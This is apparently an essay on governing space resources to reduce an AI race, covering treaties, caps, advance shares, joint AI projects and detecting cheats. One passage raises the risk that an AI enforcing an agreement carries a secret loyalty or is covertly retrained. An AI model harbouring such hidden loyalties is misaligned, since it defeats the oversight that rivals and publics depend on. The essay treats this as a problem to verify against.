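Rivals waste less when they are unequally matched. If one company could set up the mine for 50 while its rival needed 100, the first company would only have to start just before its rival could break even. It would make a profit of 50, compared with about 52 if it had no rival. A first-come rule is therefore most harmful when a race is close. In an AI race, competitors can also gain speed by skipping safety tests, so the race would add danger as well as waste money.

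### How the Moon was taken off the table

Governments have once before removed a reward for being first in space. In December 1963 the UN General Assembly declared that no country could claim the Moon, and the Outer Space Treaty made this binding in 1967. Article II of the treaty forbids countries to appropriate any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty over it, by using or occupying it, or by "any other means" (quoted in Rowan 2025, *The Geopolitical Economy of Space Resources*). *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space* (Su 2022) describes the article's purpose as preventing conflicts over competing territorial claims.

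The timing helped because neither superpower could be sure whose astronauts would reach the Moon first. Both had landed their first working probes there in 1966. Agreeing to give up any claim protected each of them in case it lost, which is consistent with the veil-of-ignorance argument. When Americans landed in 1969, Congress specified that planting the flag was not a claim of sovereignty.

But the treaty did not slow the race. On the day it opened for signature, a fire during an Apollo launch rehearsal killed three astronauts, and people at NASA later blamed the fire partly on haste. The two countries were racing for prestige, and the treaty did not reduce the prestige of winning. An agreement on asteroids could likewise fail to slow an AI race if governments are mostly racing for power on Earth.

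### What the treaty leaves open

The treaty does not settle who owns material dug up in space. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids and other bodies, while disclaiming sovereignty over the bodies themselves. Rowan lists three countries that followed: Luxembourg in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* argues that the American law matters mainly as a sign that who makes space law, and how, is changing.

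Supporters of space mining often compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the water. Su agrees that the ban on appropriation does not cover exploiting non-living resources. Rowan objects that a company's property in space depends on a government to recognise and protect it, so private claims become indirect territorial claims. ESIL's *Space Mining in Practice* describes the legality of space mining as still highly controversial among states and experts.

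Owning an asteroid's metal differs from owning the asteroid when a mine is small, because others can dig nearby. That difference disappears at the scale of a Dyson swarm. A company that turned all of Mercury into solar collectors would leave no planet for anyone else, even if it never claimed to own Mercury. The fishing rule is also a first-come rule that rewards whoever extracts fastest.

The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring space, take the same side on mining. Their signatories affirm that extraction is not inherently national appropriation, and they may declare temporary "safety zones" around their operations. According to The Space Review's *Two futures on the Moon*, the Accords began with eight countries in 2020 and had 70 by July 2026, but China and Russia have refused to sign and are planning a lunar station under their own framework. The article argues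 that America should keep writing rules through its own laws and this coalition, because its rivals would never accept a shared system that respects freedom and innovation. That may be a good way to settle how allies treat one another's Moon bases, but it does little for the AI race, because China, the country America is most worried about, is outside the coalition.

The law is even less clear on private solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A collector occupies no land and removes nothing from a celestial body, and its owner could argue that it only uses sunlight, as every satellite does. But a swarm that captured most of the Sun's output would arguably be appropriation by use, which Article II forbids. No court or treaty body has ruled on this. Article VI makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them, so the United States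 could limit an American company's swarm without a new treaty.

### The UN talks in late 2026

A working group of the UN's space committee has been negotiating principles on space resources since March 2025. By October 2025 its members still disagreed about whether to include a sentence saying that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes the sentence with its disputed wording in brackets. With the word "inherently", the sentence would permit ordinary mining but leave room to argue that extraction on a vast scale is appropriation.

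The group's chair, Steven Freeland, prepared a tidier draft for September 2026 by choosing between, combining or dropping earlier alternatives (Ünüvar, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, 2026). Governments first discussed it on 24 September. They plan up to five more meetings before a formal session in April 2027 and hope to reach consensus that year (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, 2026).

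The principles will not be binding, even if the talks succeed. According to the United Nations transcript, one delegation told the April 2026 session that the existing law was effective and that no further binding agreements were needed. The committee works by consensus among more than 100 countries. Jenet, Schuman and colleagues (2026) report in *Is COPUOS at a turning point?* that disputes over long-standing language left another of its subcommittees with only a bare procedural report in February. The UN's space office is also short of money, and Jardine (2025) found in *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* that it had cut its work back to core meetings.

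The talks could still produce wording that matters later, but they are unlikely to stop a space grab on their own. People who expect an industrial explosion have proposed more ambitious ideas.

### Bans and limits on large claims

In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests banning the ownership or use of certain kinds or quantities of space resources, or allowing it only with multilateral approval. A ban on ownership alone would achieve little, because a leader would gain power from using energy from space, with or without legal title. A limit on use would remove much more of the incentive to hurry.

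Suppose the United States and China each agreed to use no more than 0.1% of the Sun's output. Each would still have billions of times as much energy as humanity uses now. In the earlier example of a three-month pause for safety tests, the country that paused ended up with only 11% of the Solar System if industry doubled monthly. With the limit, it would reach the same 0.1% as its rival three months later, so pausing would not permanently reduce its share. However, the rival's industry would be eight times larger in the meantime, and the rival might use that advantage to ignore the limit.

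The two countries could start this between themselves and invite others to join as they became able to build in space. Each could enforce the limit on its own companies by refusing launch licences. If a government broke the limit, other governments would have to enforce it, and could cut off trade or, as a last resort, attack launch sites.

Requiring approval for each large project is more flexible but gives someone a veto. If the UN Security Council had to approve, any of its five permanent members could block a rival's project indefinitely, and a member that was behind would have a strong reason to do so. An approval system would probably need fixed grounds for refusal, or a majority vote weighted so that neither side could win alone.

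The best precedent for an outright ban is in Antarctica. In 1959, governments put their territorial claims there on hold and gave one another the right to inspect any station at any time. In 1991 they banned mining. These agreements have worked well, but nobody has yet had the means to grow rich or powerful by breaking them.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

Governments may find it easier to accept a limit that requires nothing of them today. MacAskill suggests "if… then" agreements that would take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

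The second trigger is closer to being met than it sounds. The Space Review puts the space economy at $686 billion in 2025, about 0.6% of world output of roughly $117 trillion. 80,000 Hours gives figures of just over $300 billion for private industry and $70 billion for government budgets, which together come to about 0.3%. Ordinary satellite services could therefore set off a treaty meant for Dyson swarms, and two honest governments could disagree by a factor of two about how close the trigger was. Negotiators could avoid most of both problems by counting only energy collected, or material processed, beyond Earth orbit.

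After the trigger, governments would still need time to act. An industry that starts at 1% of Earth's economy must double 6.6 times to match it, assuming Earth's economy stays the same size. That takes more than six years if the industry doubles every year, but less than seven months if it doubles every month.

A trigger also gives people a reason to build as much as they can just before it is met, in the hope of keeping what they have. To remove that incentive, the limit would have to cover existing equipment as well as new projects. Someone must also decide when the trigger has been met. The parties to the 1979 Moon Agreement promised to set up a system for sharing resources when exploitation was "about to become feasible", but they named nobody to judge when that was. This hardly mattered because, as 80,000 Hours notes, the largest space powers never joined.

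A trigger based on an intelligence explosion would need even better judges, because most of the evidence would be held by a few companies. Those companies would have to give independent assessors access to their research, and their governments would have to let foreign officials see the results.

### Consent for leaving the Solar System

MacAskill also proposes that new space laws and treaties include a clause banning travel beyond the Solar System, and claims to anything there, without international agreement. He thinks supporters of the clause might meet little resistance. 80,000 Hours reasons that governments can be generous about benefits that are centuries away because they care little about them, though it admits that this may not hold in practice.

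Because of the same indifference, the clause would barely affect today's AI race. It removes an incentive only for someone who wants the galaxies, and governments that give up nothing they care about by agreeing to it have no new reason to slow down. The clause could matter much more after an industrial explosion, when the people in control might have few other unsatisfied wants.

A ban on sending spacecraft out of the solar system would need an exception for science, since five spacecraft, including the two Voyagers, are already leaving. MacAskill would allow missions that inspectors could confirm were scientific. Inspectors would need to look inside the probes, because a telescope and a self-copying machine could leave on the same rocket.

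Whether anyone could correct a breach depends on how fast the illegal probe travels. Accelerating a 1 kg probe to 1% of light speed takes about as much energy as a large power station produces in 75 minutes, so the launch might escape notice. But the probe would need over 420 years to reach the nearest star, and an approved probe at 99% of light speed could leave almost 420 years later and still get there first. If the illegal probe also travelled at 99% of light speed, an approved probe at 99.9% would have to leave within two weeks to reach the star first. Launching the illegal probe at that speed would take as much energy as humanity now uses in nearly eight hours, which would be hard to hide today but easy for the owner of a Dyson swarm.

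### Shares agreed in advance

Instead of restraining the leader with a limit, an agreement could promise the follower a share. If each side's share doesn't depend on when it arrives, neither gains property by hurrying. MacAskill thinks that in return for a guaranteed share, China might even let the United States go through the intelligence explosion alone, if each side could monitor the other, for instance by tracking computing power and AI researchers.

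Governments have reserved shares for latecomers before. In 1988 the members of the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates satellite orbits and radio frequencies, set aside at least one position in geostationary orbit for every country. They did this because the usual first-come rule favoured rich countries that could launch early. Companies that want to mine the deep seabed have generally had to propose two sites of equal value, so that the International Seabed Authority can keep one for developing countries. But a sharing scheme can't bind a country that stays out, even if it most needs that country's cooperation. The United States never joined the Authority, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law.

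Anyone could see whether the leader had delivered the promised share, but by then it might be too late to act. The parties could reduce this problem by transferring machines at the start. The leader could, for example, give its rival 200 of the first 1,000 tons of self-copying machinery in space. If both sides' machines then doubled at the same rate, the rival would end up with a fifth of the Solar System without the leader having to hand over anything later. Launching 200 tons at Falcon Heavy's price would cost about $300 million. A leader that intended to share should find this a cheap way to prove it, although it would have to let the rival study its machines. The leader could also still attack the rival's machines later.

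### A jointly owned AI project

The four ideas so far deal with space directly. A joint AI project would instead address the AI race, by making rivals co-owners of the same AI. None of them would then gain by building it first, and whatever it made possible in space would start as common property.

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, which he has studied with Rose Hadshar. This organisation built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and these took effect in 1973. MacAskill thinks other countries were more willing to join because they knew the first terms were temporary. The United States started with 61% of the shares, and the permanent agreements limited any member to 40% of the votes on the governing board.

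Intelsat also shows the limits of the idea, because the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. MacAskill accepts that a joint AI project with China looks extremely unlikely at present, but he notes that Britain and France, South Korea and Japan, and Egypt and Israel all moved from hostility to cooperation. Those changes took years, however, and an intelligence explosion might allow only months.

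A project without China would still remove its members' incentive to race each other. MacAskill thinks it could also make more believable promises to outsiders than one country could, presumably because several governments would have to agree to break them. Its founding members would need to include the United States and some of the countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. These countries could enforce the agreement by refusing chips and chipmaking machines to a member that started a secret project, but only until someone could make the chips without them.

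A successful joint project would have no rival, so a small group that captured it could take everything. MacAskill therefore wants power balanced between the project's members. Requiring several governments to approve any major instruction to the AI would make capture harder, but it would also slow decisions when outsiders were catching up.

### Whether a winner would keep its word

A treaty can't force a government to obey once that government is stronger than all the others combined. The government wouldn't even have to break the Outer Space Treaty, because any party can leave with one year's notice. That notice would give rivals reasonable warning if industry in space doubled yearly and the country started building only when it left. But if industry doubled monthly and the country built throughout the notice period, its industry would be about 4,000 times larger by the time it was legally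 free to build.

The most promising measures are those the parties take before anyone has won. They can transfer machinery early, keep essential parts of the supply chain in several countries, and start joint projects that no member can run alone. Each makes it harder for one country to reach a position where it could ignore the others.

AI might eventually provide a stronger guarantee. If AI systems ran nearly all industry and weapons, and their designers had trained them to refuse orders that broke the agreement, a ruler would have nobody to carry out such an order. MacAskill thinks such commitments could bind people indefinitely. Rivals would first have to verify that the training had worked, that nobody had given the AI a secret loyalty, and that nobody could retrain it undetected. They can't do this reliably today.

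### Catching a cheat in time

A pause is most dangerous for the side that keeps to it. Gan notes that a company can improve its odds of winning by secretly breaking a common limit on research while everyone else obeys it. The same would be true of countries that had agreed to stop building in space. If two equal rivals stopped and one secretly started again, it would build alone until the other noticed and responded.

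| Time before the other side resumes | Cheat's final share if industry doubles yearly | Cheat's final share if industry doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 51% | 67% |
| 3 months | 54% | 89% |
| 6 months | 59% | 98% |
| 1 year | 67% | over 99.9% |

To keep the cheat's share below 60%, the honest side would have to respond within seven months in the slower case but within about 18 days in the faster one. Yearly inspections might be adequate in the slower case but would be useless in the faster one.

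The penalty matters as much as the speed. If the only consequence of cheating is that both sides go back to equal shares, a country that cares only about its share has nothing to lose by trying. Suppose a country that cheats successfully gets an 89% share, but one that is caught has to accept 25% instead of the agreed 50%. With linear preferences, cheating is then worse than complying if the chance of being caught is above about 61%. An agreement therefore needs a punishment that leaves a cheating country worse off than if it had complied, and someone able to impose it.

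MacAskill thinks realistic spying would make it very hard to hide a sudden acceleration in AI on Earth, and that the United States and China could build trust through a series of small tests. For example, one country could promise to limit how many new power stations it builds each year and keep that promise, and the other could then do the same. He also thinks the leaders of both countries would probably dislike an economy that doubled every six months, because people at the top have the most to lose from upheaval. However, repeated cooperation works only while no single breach can decide the contest, so these promises have to start early.

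The start of a large space project would be the easiest part to detect. Early-warning satellites can already detect the heat of large rockets, and a project that needed thousands of tons of equipment would require many launches. After that, factories on the Moon or an asteroid could expand without further launches from Earth. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty gives countries a reciprocal right to visit one another's stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies after reasonable notice, but it doesn't mention free-floating collectors.

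Stone worried that a builder could hide thin collectors by turning them edge-on to Earth, but collectors gathering full power could rarely be hidden this way. They have to face the Sun, so they can be edge-on to Earth only where the directions to the Sun and Earth are at right angles. That happens at only two points on an orbit inside Earth's and nowhere on a circular orbit outside it. A builder could tilt the collectors and accept less power, but a few telescopes far from Earth would then see them from other angles. Individual collectors might still be too faint to find, so telescopes are better at revealing a large swarm than a small one.

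AI could help verify an agreement by searching every satellite image and shipping record for signs of a breach, which no team of analysts could do quickly enough. It could also inspect sites without revealing their secrets. Governments resist inspections partly because inspectors might be spies, but an AI could examine a factory or data centre, report only whether the site was within the limits, and then be erased. Both sides would need to trust the AI, and could perhaps establish that trust by building it together and running it on hardware that each had checked.

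### Stopping a grab while others still can

Detection is useful only if somebody acts on it. For a while, other countries would have many options, including embargoes, refusing to supply chips, cyberattacks, and destroying uncrewed machines in space. These would stop working once the grabber could supply itself and defend its launch sites. As MacAskill and Moorhouse argued, a clear rule against grabs would make early action more likely.

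Governments might have to decide very quickly how to respond to a reported breach. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times faster, in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had only a day to decide. Governments could prepare by agreeing on steps in advance: an immediate inspection when someone reports a breach, then a halt to launches, then an embargo, and only then force. A country that knew the steps would also be less likely to mistake an inspection for the start of a war.

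Some governments may already be preparing to act without any such agreement. In July 2026, journalists published documents that, according to The Space Review, describe a 2023 meeting of Chinese and Russian defence researchers to plan weapons against SpaceX's Starlink satellites. One Chinese presentation called the network a "space blockade" and proposed cheap weapons that could destroy satellites faster than SpaceX could replace them. If rivals disagree about what counts as a grab, one side's enforcement will look like an unprovoked attack to the other.

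Interceptors in orbit, which a first mover could use to shut rivals out of space, could also stop anyone who broke an agreement. But the country that owned them would be the one most able to break the agreement, so they would be safe only under joint control. Attacking a nuclear power's launch sites would be even more dangerous. Threats like these are believable mainly when letting someone seize space would be worse than a war, which is another reason to rely on milder measures while they still work.

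### Rules written too early

People who write rules for a technology before they understand it often get the rules wrong. MacAskill points out that the Outer Space Treaty refers throughout to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as though the rest of the Solar System were an afterthought, even though it holds vastly more resources than the Moon. A treaty written now could contain similar mistakes about digital minds or technologies nobody has imagined yet, and if AI helped to enforce it, people might be unable to correct those mistakes.

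MacAskill's answer is to make major commitments temporary, as Intelsat's founders did. Thomas Jefferson went further and argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, so that the dead could not govern the living. During an intelligence explosion, 19 years could be far too long, so MacAskill suggests that a law might instead expire after AI systems had done a certain amount of computation. Reviews would then become more frequent as events sped up.

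A ban with a known end date has its own danger, because everyone would know when the race will start. Rivals would spend the last years preparing, and the strongest would have little reason to renew the ban. Negotiators could avoid this by letting permissions expire while the ban continued. A company might lease an asteroid for ten years and then lose its right to mine unless the parties renewed the lease. If they failed to agree, the asteroid would go unmined, and nobody would gain by having been ready first. The parties would also need a way to amend the ban, which would require enough votes from both leading and trailing countries that neither group could rewrite it alone.
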